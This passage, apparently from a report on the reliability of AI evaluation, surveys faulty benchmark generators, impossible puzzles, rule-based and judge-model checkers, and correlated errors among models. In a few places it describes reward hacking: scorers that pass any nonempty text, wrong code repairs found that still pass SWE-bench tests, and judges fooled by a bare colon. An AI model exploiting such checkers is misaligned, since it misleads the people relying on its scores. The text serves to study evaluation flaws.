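In futoshiki, the player fills a grid so that no number repeats in a row or column and every "greater than" or "less than" sign between cells holds. SynLogic's generator starts from a valid grid but adds the signs regardless of the numbers, so each sign has a one in two chance of being wrong. With the default four signs, the stored solution satisfies all of them in (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, of puzzles. The other puzzles may have a different solution or none.

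Another sampling fault produces impossible shapes. A Reasoning Gym geometry task gives all but one of the angles of a convex polygon (one with no inward-pointing corners) and asks for the last. The generator checks only that the missing angle is positive, though every angle in a convex polygon must also be less than 180°. It would therefore accept a four-sided shape with angles of 40°, 50°, 60° and 210°.

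The syllogism checker has a fault that makes it label some invalid arguments as valid, such as "all cats are animals, all dogs are animals, therefore all cats are dogs." The conclusion doesn't follow, because neither premise is about all animals. The checker misses this because it tests only the two terms in the conclusion ("cats" and "dogs"), not the term that links the premises ("animals").

In the task on powers, the generator may compute (−2)² = 4 but print −2², which by convention means −4. The mistake changes the answer only when the exponent is even, because (−2)³ and −2³ are both −8.

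The faulty scorer is in a true-or-false task about the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells. It applies Python's "bool" function to both the response and the stored answer. That function treats any nonempty text as true, including the word "False", so the two match and any nonempty response gets full marks.

### Why one mistake repeats

A mistake in a template affects every instance that triggers it, including those not yet generated, whereas a slip in hand labelling gives only one question a wrong answer. The Game of Life scorer is wrong about every incorrect response, the futoshiki generator stores a wrong solution about 94% of the time, and the task on powers fails only for certain numbers. Drawing more questions from the same template measures the distorted score more precisely but doesn't correct it.

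The repetition makes common faults easy to find, and one correction fixes every instance. Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects 2% of a template's instances, someone who reads 20 of them has a 67% chance of seeing no faulty ones (0.98²⁰). They would need to read 149 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, whereas someone who reads the code might spot the fault immediately.

### How the audit worked

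Sileo and colleagues used language models to look for faults in two ways. First, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6 read the source code, sample questions, stored answers and scorers. Second, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered sample questions at the two lowest difficulty settings, where a lost mark is more likely to mean that the question is faulty. When an answer lost marks, a stronger Claude model and then a person examined the case. The researchers never treated a model's opinion as proof, and they reproduced each confirmed fault by hand.

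The second method can't reveal the fault in the Game of Life scorer, because no response to that task ever loses marks. It can also miss faults that appear only at harder settings.

The count of 13 is conservative. In six other Reasoning Gym tasks, the library stores one answer where others may also be valid. Sileo and colleagues leave these tasks out because a better scorer could accept the other answers, but the current scorers will mark some correct responses wrong. The count also excludes the leg-counting task, although its answers depend on an unstated convention about claws.

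Sileo and colleagues stress that these results do not rank the collections by quality. They had repeatedly corrected their own collection, Reasoning Core, during development, and their early reviews found faults there too. They audited the other two collections afterwards, and describe those audits as neither independent nor blinded. The results are therefore poor evidence that Reasoning Core is better, or that 12% of all generators are faulty. But a few confirmed defects are enough to refute the claim that computed answers are automatically correct.

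### Puzzles that nobody could solve

The best-known case of impossible test questions comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which reported that reasoning models' accuracy fell to near zero once puzzles passed a certain size. In River Crossing, one of its four puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat that can't cross empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. For more than three actor–agent pairs, the boat held three people.

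Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in such a boat, so the models had scored zero on puzzles with no solution. The limit was already known when the Apple study appeared. *LLM+AL* (2025) had repeated it five months earlier for a closely related puzzle about missionaries and cannibals.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which the puzzle can be solved with a boat that holds k people. If k is 2 or 3, at most 2k − 1 pairs can cross, which is three pairs with a two-person boat and five with a three-person boat. If k is 4 or more, any number of pairs can cross.

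A boat for four is enough for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so nobody breaks the rule. The same method gets 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. A boat for three holds only one complete pair, so some pairs have to split up, and the order of the crossings starts to matter.

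This could happen even if Apple's scoring program had no mistakes. The program checked proposed moves against the rules, so it could correctly reject every response to an impossible puzzle without anyone noticing that no response could pass. BeyondBench, the benchmark described in the first section, avoids this by computing the solutions first and dropping any problem that has none. A computer could have run the same check on Apple's puzzle almost instantly, because with six pairs there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to place twelve people and a boat on two banks.

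Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution and making ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and plotting scores against it can falsely suggest a collapse.

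In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases with six or more pairs. They argue that their main finding still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve. This is a fair defence of their results for the models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs, so the failure was not a limit of reasoning models in general.

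The impossible puzzles also don't discredit the rest of the study. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Lawsen's argument that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the full list of moves was too long to write out. They asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks.

An impossible puzzle can make a good question if the evaluator knows it is impossible. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses solvers to sort generated puzzles into solvable and unsolvable, and gives credit for recognising the unsolvable ones. One of its puzzles asks the player to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. The solver tries every possible expression, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 have the solution 8/(3 − 8/3) = 24, but ordinary computer arithmetic gives slightly less than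 24, so a program that tested for exactly 24 would wrongly label the puzzle unsolvable.

### Rewritten problems and machine-checked proofs

Some evaluators make new questions by having a language model rewrite existing ones, which adds more opportunities for error. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, measured how often three such methods stored a correct answer. They used GSM8K, the school word problems from the section on memorisation, and MATH, a harder set of competition-style problems:

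| Method | How it makes a new question | Correct keys, GSM8K (%) | Correct keys, MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | Writes a similar question | 87.1 | 80.0 |
| ITD | Rewords the question but keeps the calculation | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| VarBench | Turns numbers into variables and writes code for the answer | 95.1 | 87.4 |

Between 5% and 13% of the GSM8K answers and between 13% and 20% of the MATH answers were wrong or unverified. VarBench did best on both sets, probably because it computes new answers with code.

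Zhou and colleagues also describe three ways in which VarBench's candidate questions fail, though later checks catch some of these failures. The code may crash, for instance because it uses an undefined variable. It may run but return the wrong answer. Or the question itself may make no sense because the program changed a number that should have stayed fixed. One such question begins "A week has 8 days" and asks for the number of hours in a week. The code would return 192, so a model that answered 168 would be marked wrong.

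To avoid such errors, Zhou and colleagues developed RePro, which keeps a rewritten problem only if a computer can check a proof of its answer. It uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify step by step:

1. A language model rewrites the problem without solving it, then screens out versions that are ambiguous or unrealistic.
2. A second model translates the problem into a formal statement in Lean.
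3. A language model judges three times whether the statement means the same as the question. RePro rejects the statement unless all three judgments agree that it does.
4. A third model gets up to three attempts to write a proof, which Lean checks.
5. A language model copies the answer from the proof and checks that it is the quantity the question asks for.

One original problem is to find the price per page, in cents, of two 50-page notebooks that cost $5 in total. In the new version, a student pays $16 for four 80-sheet sketchbooks. A Lean proof confirms that 1,600 cents divided by 320 sheets is 5, so the key is correct. But the original answer was also 5 cents, so a model that had memorised it would still get the new question right. The proof therefore supports premise 2 (a correct key) but not premise 1 (novelty).

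Lean's check in step 4 is extremely reliable, but it applies only to the formal statement. The language model in step 3 has to check whether that statement matches the question. Suppose a question asks how many 40-seat buses 100 people need. Lean would accept a proof that 100/40 = 5/2, but the right answer is 3. The instructions for step 3 warn about rounding, but the model may still miss such a mismatch. Language models do make mistakes about meaning. One changed the meaning of 38% of the InfiniteScienceGym questions it rewrote. RePro asks the model three times, but this adds little protection because the setting it uses makes the responses nearly identical. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this step is a screen and not a formal guarantee.

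The RePro paper reports that 100% of RePro's answers are correct, but this follows from its acceptance rule. The paper counts an answer as correct if it has a valid proof and matches the question, and RePro discards everything else. The human review is better evidence. Reviewers examined 600 of the retained problems without seeing the proofs and found no errors. If they missed nothing, the true error rate is probably below 0.5%. However, they also agreed with the automatic verdict on all 1,800 problems from the other methods. Perfect agreement is surprising for human reviewers, so an independent repeat would be useful.

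The proofs also limit which problems the test can include. RePro produced an acceptable new version of 88.3% of the GSM8K problems and 59.2% of the MATH problems. The rate fell from 92.2% at the easiest MATH level to 33.7% at the hardest, and was zero for 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition. Zhou and colleagues compensate by sampling until they have about 200 problems at each MATH level, but the accepted problems may still be the easiest to prove within each level. The model that wrote the proofs had only eight billion parameters, so stronger models should be able to cover many more problems.

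### Testing a generator automatically

Software developers routinely write tests for their programs, and evaluators can do the same for generators. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, have a language model write generators for planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks or delivering packages by truck. A second program then tests what each generator produces:

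| Kind of fault | What the tests check |
|---|---|
| Code | The generator loads, finishes without an error and stays within a time limit |
| File | The problem is readable and has the requested size |
| Quality | The goal isn't already met, and a quick calculation doesn't show that it is unreachable |
| Constraints | The problem obeys the rules of its domain and any extra conditions the user has set |

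Each generator has to produce 200 problems of ten different sizes. The language model receives a report on the failures and tries to improve the generator's code, and the cycle repeats for ten minutes. All 20 generators eventually passed every test on all 200 problems. When someone later uses a generator, each new problem must pass the same tests, and the program returns nothing if the problem fails.

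As with RePro, a perfect score here means that the problems passed the researchers' own tests. One of those tests can pass unsolvable problems. To check quickly whether a goal is reachable, the program solves an easier version of the problem in which actions never use anything up. If this version has no solution, neither does the real problem. But if a robot has to open two locked doors with one single-use key, it still has the key after opening the first door in the easier version, so the unsolvable problem passes. A full search would catch this, but it can take far too long on large problems.

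A generator can also pass by producing the same safe problem every time, so Müller and colleagues measure how much the problems differ and report this to the language model as well. Six of the ten generators without extra conditions produced more varied problems than the handwritten generators from a 2023 planning competition. The generator for a floor-painting task produced less varied problems, partly because it always created only one robot.

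Sileo and colleagues run simpler tests on every generator in Reasoning Core, including checks that the stored answer gets full marks and that answers to unrelated questions don't always get them. The second check would expose the Game of Life scorer, but neither would expose the syllogism checker, because the scorer gives full marks to the wrong answer the checker stored. To find that fault, an evaluator needs a second source of answers, such as a separately written program or a few arguments that a logician has already classified.

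### What wrong keys do to scores

Suppose that a share w of the answer keys is wrong and that a model never gives the wrong answer in the key by accident. A model that answers a share a of all questions correctly will then score a(1 − w). A perfect model can't score more than 1 − w:

| Wrong keys | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model that is right 90% of the time | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
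| 0% | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| 5% | 95% | 85.5% | 9.5 |
| 13% | 87% | 78.3% | 8.7 |
| 20% | 80% | 72% | 8 |

The last row roughly matches the Auto-Dataset results on MATH, if all the answers that failed the check were wrong. Wrong answer keys lower every model's score and bring the scores closer together, so the test needs more questions to tell the models apart.

Wrong keys shrink the differences between models' scores more on true-or-false questions, because a model gains a mark whenever both its answer and the key are wrong. If 20% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 80% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, so the difference between them falls from 10 points to 6.

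Wrong answer keys can rank a worse model above a better one if the worse model makes the same mistake as the generator. Suppose 10% of the syllogisms in a test are invalid arguments that the checker marks as valid. A perfect model scores 90%. Another model accepts all of these invalid arguments and also gets 5% of the other questions wrong, so it scores 10% + 0.95 × 90% = 95.5%. Training on the faulty generator could produce such a model, since it would be rewarded each time it accepted one of the invalid arguments.

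The audit of Reasoning Gym doesn't translate directly into a maximum score, because several of the faults affect only some instances and the Game of Life scorer gives every model full marks. If all 13 faulty tasks had only wrong answer keys and every task counted equally, a perfect model would score 87.6%.

An evaluator who has estimated the share of wrong keys, w, can correct a model's score by dividing it by 1 − w, but the result may be very uncertain. If a model scores 72% and a check of 100 randomly chosen questions finds 20 wrong keys, the corrected score is 90%. But the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%, which puts the model's real accuracy between 82% and nearly 100%. Finding the faulty questions, repairing the generator and running the test again is better. Questions on which several strong models agree with each other but disagree with the key are a good place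 to start.

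## Marking responses without human labels

Even when the answer key is right, a checker has to decide whether a response matches it (premise 3), and some questions have no key. Software testers call any source of correct outputs an oracle, and they call the difficulty of knowing which output is correct the oracle problem. Weyuker (1982) first stated this problem in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if finding the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice.

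A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a right response or accept a wrong one. Four methods of marking are listed here from the strictest to the loosest:

| Method | What it needs | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers | A stored number, its unit and a tolerance | The response is close to the stored number |
| Comparing formulas | A stored formula and an algebra program | The two formulas are equal |
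| Running a plan or program | Rules and a goal, or a set of test inputs | The plan works, or the program works on those inputs |
| Simulating a design | A simulator and measurable requirements | The design meets those requirements in the simulator |

### Comparing numbers

Suppose the answer key for our pulley is 1.96 m/s². A checker that ignored units would reject 196 cm/s², which is right, and accept 1.96 cm/s², which is wrong. Comparing the number and the unit separately would still reject 196 cm/s², because both differ from the key. The checker has to convert the units before comparing, unless the evaluator asks for the answer in m/s².

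In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) report that scientific notation and differences in precision also cause errors in rule-based checkers. One of their scoring schemes instead uses a judge model, which marks the unit as a separate criterion.

The checker also needs a suitable tolerance, as the section on simulator output explains, and a percentage tolerance is a bad choice for whole numbers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a checker that allows a relative error of 0.01%. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards. If the question asks for a count, the checker should require an exact match.

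### Comparing formulas

The tension in the pulley's rope is 2m₁m₂g/(m₁ + m₂), but a model might write the equivalent formula 2g/(1/m₁ + 1/m₂). An algebra program can confirm that the two are equal by simplifying their difference to zero. If the program can't reach zero, the formulas may still be equal. For example, √(m²) equals m only when m isn't negative, so the program may reject a correct formula unless the evaluator specifies that masses are positive.

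Many rejections have simpler causes. Xin took correct answers, rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, and gave them to four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop could make it reject a correct answer. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on half of the rewrites. Models don't produce these variations equally often, so the figures don't measure how many real responses the checkers would reject.

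*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on real responses to mathematics problems. When any of the checkers accepted a response, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But on average they rejected 14% of correct responses, and about 22% on the hardest set of problems. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of correct responses. They also rejected more correct responses from stronger models, so they would tend to understate those models' lead.

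*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The share of correct responses that the checker rejected may be much lower. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a checker rejects all 20 wrong responses and 12 right ones. Then 37.5% of the rejected responses are correct (12 of 32), but the checker has rejected only 15% of the correct responses (12 of 80).

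Some equivalent answers are hard to recognise with rules. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the key uses a special symbol for a condition that the response spells out, which is that a number has no prime factors above 10¹⁰⁰. The Math-Verify library rejected the response, but OpenAI's o3 accepted it. An evaluator can check responses with rules first and send only those that the rules reject to a language model. Huang and colleagues found that this recovered about three percentage points of the right responses, and more than 98% of the accepted responses were still right.

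### Running a plan or a program

A checker can mark a plan by carrying it out. For the Tower of Hanoi, it makes each move in turn, confirms that no disk lands on a smaller one, and checks the final position. A solution with more moves than necessary passes unless the question asks for the shortest. In that case, the checker also needs the minimum number of moves.

This check is complete because a plan describes a single course of action. But a program has to work on many inputs, and a checker can try only some of them. For example, if the task is to return the larger of two numbers and the tests use the pairs (3, 5) and (2, 9), a program that always returns the second number passes both tests.

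Real test sets have similar gaps. According to Gupta and Joshi, using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. For 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, another set of programming tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that stricter tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these accepted programs were wrong.

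### Simulating a design

An engineering problem can have many good solutions that look nothing alike. For example, infinitely many controllers can keep a heated tank at the right temperature. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, give this example to explain why their benchmark, EngDesign, marks designs by simulation. It has 101 tasks in nine fields, including robotics, structural design and analog circuits. The marking works like this:

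1. The model describes its reasoning and enters its design, such as a set of controller settings or a piece of code, in a fixed format.
2. A program extracts the design and runs it in software suited to the field, such as a circuit simulator.
3. The program compares the measured performance with the task's requirements. For a controller, these might cover how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots.
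4. It reports a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log of the simulation.

A design can earn partial credit without passing, for instance if a controller is stable but too slow. Each task comes with a reference design that meets every requirement, which proves the task is possible, but the checker doesn't compare responses with this design.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, 34.4%, and GPT-4o's was 15.7%. None of the 12 models passed any of the five analog circuit tasks. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. In a separate experiment with 71 of the tasks, the models received their scores and simulation logs and could revise their designs. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%. This experiment also tests how well a model uses feedback.

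Nobody has to mark the individual responses, but graduate students and researchers wrote the tasks and marking programs beforehand, and engineering faculty reviewed them. The tasks are also fixed, so a model could pass by submitting a memorised reference design.

### Why these checkers need no stored answers

A checker that uses an answer key can accept only responses that match an answer in the key. A checker that runs a plan or simulates a design tests whether the response does what the question asked, so it can accept solutions that nobody has thought of, even when there are infinitely many correct ones. Testing a solution can also be much easier than finding one. For example, two proposed prime factors of a large number can be checked by multiplying them, which is much easier than finding them.

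The requirements then define what counts as correct, so a missing requirement has much the same effect as a wrong answer key. If the tank's requirements limit the heating time but not the heater's power, a design with an impossibly powerful heater will pass. A fault in the simulator can also let a bad design pass.

### When independent solvers agree

Some questions have no answer key, no test that a program can run and no simulator. An evaluator might give such a question to several models and treat their shared answer as the key. If the models make unrelated mistakes, their wrong answers will rarely match, so agreement is strong evidence that the answer is correct. But models, like simulators, can agree because they make the same mistake.

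Suppose each solver is right on 80% of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. In the first row of this table, all errors are independent. In the second, every solver gives the same wrong answer to 10% of the questions, and errors on the rest are independent:

| Errors | Unanimous answers that are right, 3 solvers | Unanimous answers that are right, 10 solvers |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
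| Some shared | 86% | 73% |

When solvers share misconceptions, adding more solvers makes unanimous answers less reliable. Ten solvers rarely all get a question right, but they still all give the same wrong answer to any question where they share a misconception.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared four models from different companies. When all four agreed on a MATH-500 problem, they were right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they were right 76.9% of the time when they agreed. The GPQA figure is based on only 26 unanimous answers, six of which were marked wrong.

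Liu examined those six and found that two were correct answers in an unexpected format. In a third, the models gave an energy as 1,900 kJ per mole and the key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kJ per gram, so this is arguably a marking problem too. The clearest shared mistake is in a question about a particle accelerator, where all four models calculated 2,500 revolutions but the key is 3,536.

Other studies find that shared errors are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for evaluators, who would naturally choose the most accurate models as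 solvers.

A majority vote among models doesn't reliably pick the correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

The resulting scores also favour some models over others. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, less accurate models scored too high because they gained marks for mistakes they shared with the key. More accurate models scored too low because they lost marks whenever they were right and the key was wrong. An evaluator could keep only the questions on which all the solvers agree, but this would tend to remove the hardest ones.

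### Checking whether answers fit together

Sometimes we don't know the answer to a question but know how the answer should change when we change the question. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. For our ideal pulley, doubling both masses must leave the acceleration unchanged, because only their ratio matters.

To use this rule, we ask a model about masses of 12 and 8 kg, and then about 24 and 16 kg. If it answers 1.96 and 3.92 m/s², at least one answer is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the right one. If it gives the same answer twice, it passes, but both answers may still be wrong.

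Here are the correct formula and two wrong ones, tested with this rule and two others. Swapping the masses should reverse the sign of the acceleration, and removing the lighter mass should leave the heavier one in free fall, at 9.81 m/s²:

| Question | g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂) | g(m₁ − m₂)/m₁ | g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 8 kg | 1.96 | 3.27 | 3.77 |
| 24 and 16 kg | 1.96 | 3.27 | 3.77 |
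| 8 and 12 kg | −1.96 | −4.91 (fails) | −3.77 |
| 12 and 0 kg | 9.81 | 9.81 | 9.81 |

The second formula passes the doubling test but fails the test that swaps the masses. The third passes every test, although its answer to the original question is nearly twice the correct one.

We could catch the third formula with another rule. Adding the same mass to both sides doesn't change the net pull of gravity, so acceleration times total mass must stay the same. But anyone who knows this rule is close to deriving the correct formula, and could then use it to compute the answer key. Metamorphic relations are most useful when we know something about how the answer behaves but can't calculate it.

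The relation also has to be correct. If the pulley is a solid disc of 4 kg, doubling the two hanging masses but not the pulley raises the acceleration from 1.78 to 1.87 m/s². An evaluator who applied the rule for an ideal pulley would reject a model that answered both questions correctly.

Metamorphic relations can test checkers as well as models. Xin's experiment relied on the relation that rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning must not change the checker's verdict.

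### How much a judge model needs the answer key

Many evaluators ask a judge model to mark written responses, especially long ones that may need claim-by-claim checking. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, November 2026) tested how well this works when the judge doesn't have the answer. The study used 755 questions about perovskites, a family of materials for solar cells. A typical question might be about the median efficiency of a certain type of cell. A program computed every answer from a database of 45,441 records of experimental devices.

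Six systems, all using the language model Qwen3-14B, answered all the questions, giving 4,530 responses. One answered from memory, four searched scientific papers in different ways, and one searched papers and could also query the database. Overall, 20.4% of the responses were correct.

Three judge models then marked the responses under three conditions. They saw either the correct answer and its tolerance, the material that the system had retrieved, or only the question and response. Agreement here means agreement with the computed key, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

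| Judge | What it saw | Agreement | Wrong responses accepted (%) | Right responses rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.98 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9 | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and response only | 0.56 | 11.1 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 0.67 | 10.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.23 | 30.1 | 40.9 |
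| Qwen3-14B | Question and response only | 0.09 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct answer | 0.62 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.25 | 25.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and response only | 0.11 | 58.0 | 22.4 |

When Opus was given the correct answer, it only had to find the claim in a few sentences of text and compare the two, which it did almost perfectly. Without the answer, it had to judge whether a number was plausible. The retrieved material hardly helped, because eight passages can't establish a median over hundreds of papers.

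A judge can also get the average nearly right while marking many responses wrongly. When Opus saw the retrieved material, it marked 20.8% of responses correct, and the true figure was 20.4%. But it rejected a third of the correct responses, which lowered its total by 6.8 percentage points, and accepted enough wrong ones to raise it by 7.1 points.

When the two Qwen judges were given only the questions and responses, they ranked the worst system first. That system answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Qwen3-14B had also written the responses, so it may have judged its own mistakes plausible. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, may share many of those mistakes.

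The Qwen judges' rankings had little relation to the correct order. On a scale where 1 is the correct order, 0 is no relation and −1 is a complete reversal, they scored 0.07 and 0.20. Han and colleagues call this an inverted leaderboard, which is a little too strong because neither score is negative. Opus scored 0.73 when judging without the answer and 1 with it.

Without the correct answer, Opus still overestimated the accuracy of the best system, the one with access to the database. It accepted 46.6% of the system's wrong responses and put the system's accuracy at 66.4%, when it was actually 52.6%. Seeing the database queries helped Opus spot errors such as a mean calculated instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong responses.

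The computed key has weaknesses too. Six of its 755 answers depend on records of unusually efficient cells, which were probably tested under dim indoor light. Leaving those six questions out barely changes the results.

### Panels of judges and how to fool them

If one judge is unreliable, an evaluator might use several and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judge models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The correction used earlier for related marking criteria gives the number of independent votes:

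9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 99.99%. The best single judge did as well as the panel or better. However, an answer counted as right if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many statements on which people disagreed. Some of the "errors" may therefore be reasonable answers.

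Mixing different kinds of judge helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier models provided the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes on one set of comparisons. Adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.8. Choosing frontier models from different companies made little difference, because their errors were about as correlated as those of two Gemini models.

Judges can also reward responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved a response that was just a colon. A model under test is unlikely to produce such a response by chance, but it may learn to if its developers train it with the same judge. Lilienthal and colleagues used GPT-oss 120B as a judge during training, so they had Claude Haiku 5.5, from a different company, mark all the responses in the final test.

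## Where human review is still needed

Every automatic checker applies rules that somebody chose. A program can confirm that a response matches the key or meets the stated requirements, but it can't fully settle four other matters:

- whether the wording asks what the designer meant
- whether the questions represent real work
- whether the reasoning behind a response was sound
- whether an unexpected response is a valid alternative

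Programs can still help with all four, mostly by finding the cases that deserve a person's attention.

### Does the wording ask what the designer meant?

Suppose our pulley generator stores 0.98 m, the distance each mass moves in the first second, but the question asks how far apart the masses are after that second if they start level. The right answer is 1.96 m. A program that compared the description with the simulation would find nothing wrong, because the masses match. Somebody has to read the question and know which distance the designer had in mind.

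*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a real project that turned the analysis of a fruit-fly experiment, in which scientists control neurons with light, into seven tasks for AI agents. The tasks run from tracking the flies on video to testing whether the light changed how they walked. The early prompts often left out details that the scientists took for granted. One task asked for velocities, which depend on the change between consecutive video frames. A video of n frames has only n − 1 changes, and agents handled the missing value in different ways. Another task asked for a statistical test without saying what counts as one measurement, such as a single step or one fly's average.

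A prompt can also give too much information. An early version of one task named the scientists' own method for deciding when a leg is on the ground, and the agents kept to that type of method. When Horstmann and colleagues removed the hint, the solutions became more varied.

Chandra and colleagues found two ambiguous prompts in their set of 50 physics problems only after the final runs, when an automated analysis of the answers revealed conventions that the prompts hadn't fully specified. They widened the answer key to accept the conventions that had appeared. This is a sensible fix, but a later model could use another valid convention and be marked wrong. They also warn that other ambiguities may remain.

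An evaluator can look for ambiguous questions before publishing a test by giving each question to several strong models and grouping their answers. Two large groups of answers suggest that the question can be read in two ways. A person then has to decide whether the second reading is legitimate or a common mistake.

### Do the questions represent real work?

Prabhudesai and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a generated test can substitute for one written by people. They compared models' accuracy on Sim2Reason's generated questions with their accuracy on olympiad mechanics problems and found a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean exactly the same order). Models therefore rank in roughly the same order on both, which makes the generated questions useful to a developer who wants a cheap way to compare models.

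The correlation is less precise than it looks. The paper's text doesn't say how many points were used to calculate it, and it describes them as "models/runs", so some may be versions of the same model. If there were ten independent points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. We can check it roughly using the scores in the earlier table on training with Sim2Reason. For the five models before training, the rank correlation is 0.9, although a random ordering would have a 5 in 120 chance of a correlation at least that high. When we add the same models after training, it falls to 0.75, because training on generated questions raised some models' scores on those questions far more than their olympiad scores.

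Two tests can also rank models in a similar order without measuring the same ability, since larger models tend to do better at most things. A stricter check would compare models of similar general ability, or test whether scores on generated pulley questions predict scores on real pulley problems better than they predict scores on real collision problems.

Even a perfect correlation with olympiad problems wouldn't show how well either test represents research. Chandra and colleagues point out that in theoretical physics, a calculation with a checkable answer comes late, after physicists have built a theory, asked the right questions about it and turned those questions into calculations. This is one of their explanations for why AI agents can solve nearly all of the paper's problems but haven't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves.

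Task length matters too. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 passed the final statistical task in the fly study in all six attempts when given correct inputs. When agents had to carry out the whole analysis from the raw video, none of 12 attempts passed. In one follow-up, Horstmann and colleagues replaced the output of every earlier stage with the correct one, and the last stage of Claude Code's analysis then passed in two of three attempts. Most of the trouble had therefore come from the earlier stages. Most generated tests consist of short, separate questions, which would not have revealed this problem.

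Another way to judge relevance is to ask people in the field. Bentham and Srikumar recruited 19 experts, all with a PhD or working towards one, and showed each three of InfiniteScienceGym's invented research projects from their own field. The experts rated the folders, file names, column names, values and level of messiness, and said whether they could tell the project was simulated. On all six questions, the typical rating was significantly better than neutral.

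The expert ratings are weaker support than they may sound. The statistical test counts only how many ratings fall on each side of neutral, so with 19 independent ratings, 14 favourable ones would be enough to pass, however unfavourable the other five were. The study covered 6 of the benchmark's 22 fields. The experts judged the data files, not the questions, so the study doesn't show whether a scientist would want to know the answers. Bentham and Srikumar say that a high score should not count as evidence of broad scientific competence.

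### Was the reasoning sound?

A model's answers on fresh questions are enough to support the claim that it calculates pulley accelerations correctly. Claiming that it reasons like a scientist requires more evidence, because bad reasoning can still produce a right answer.

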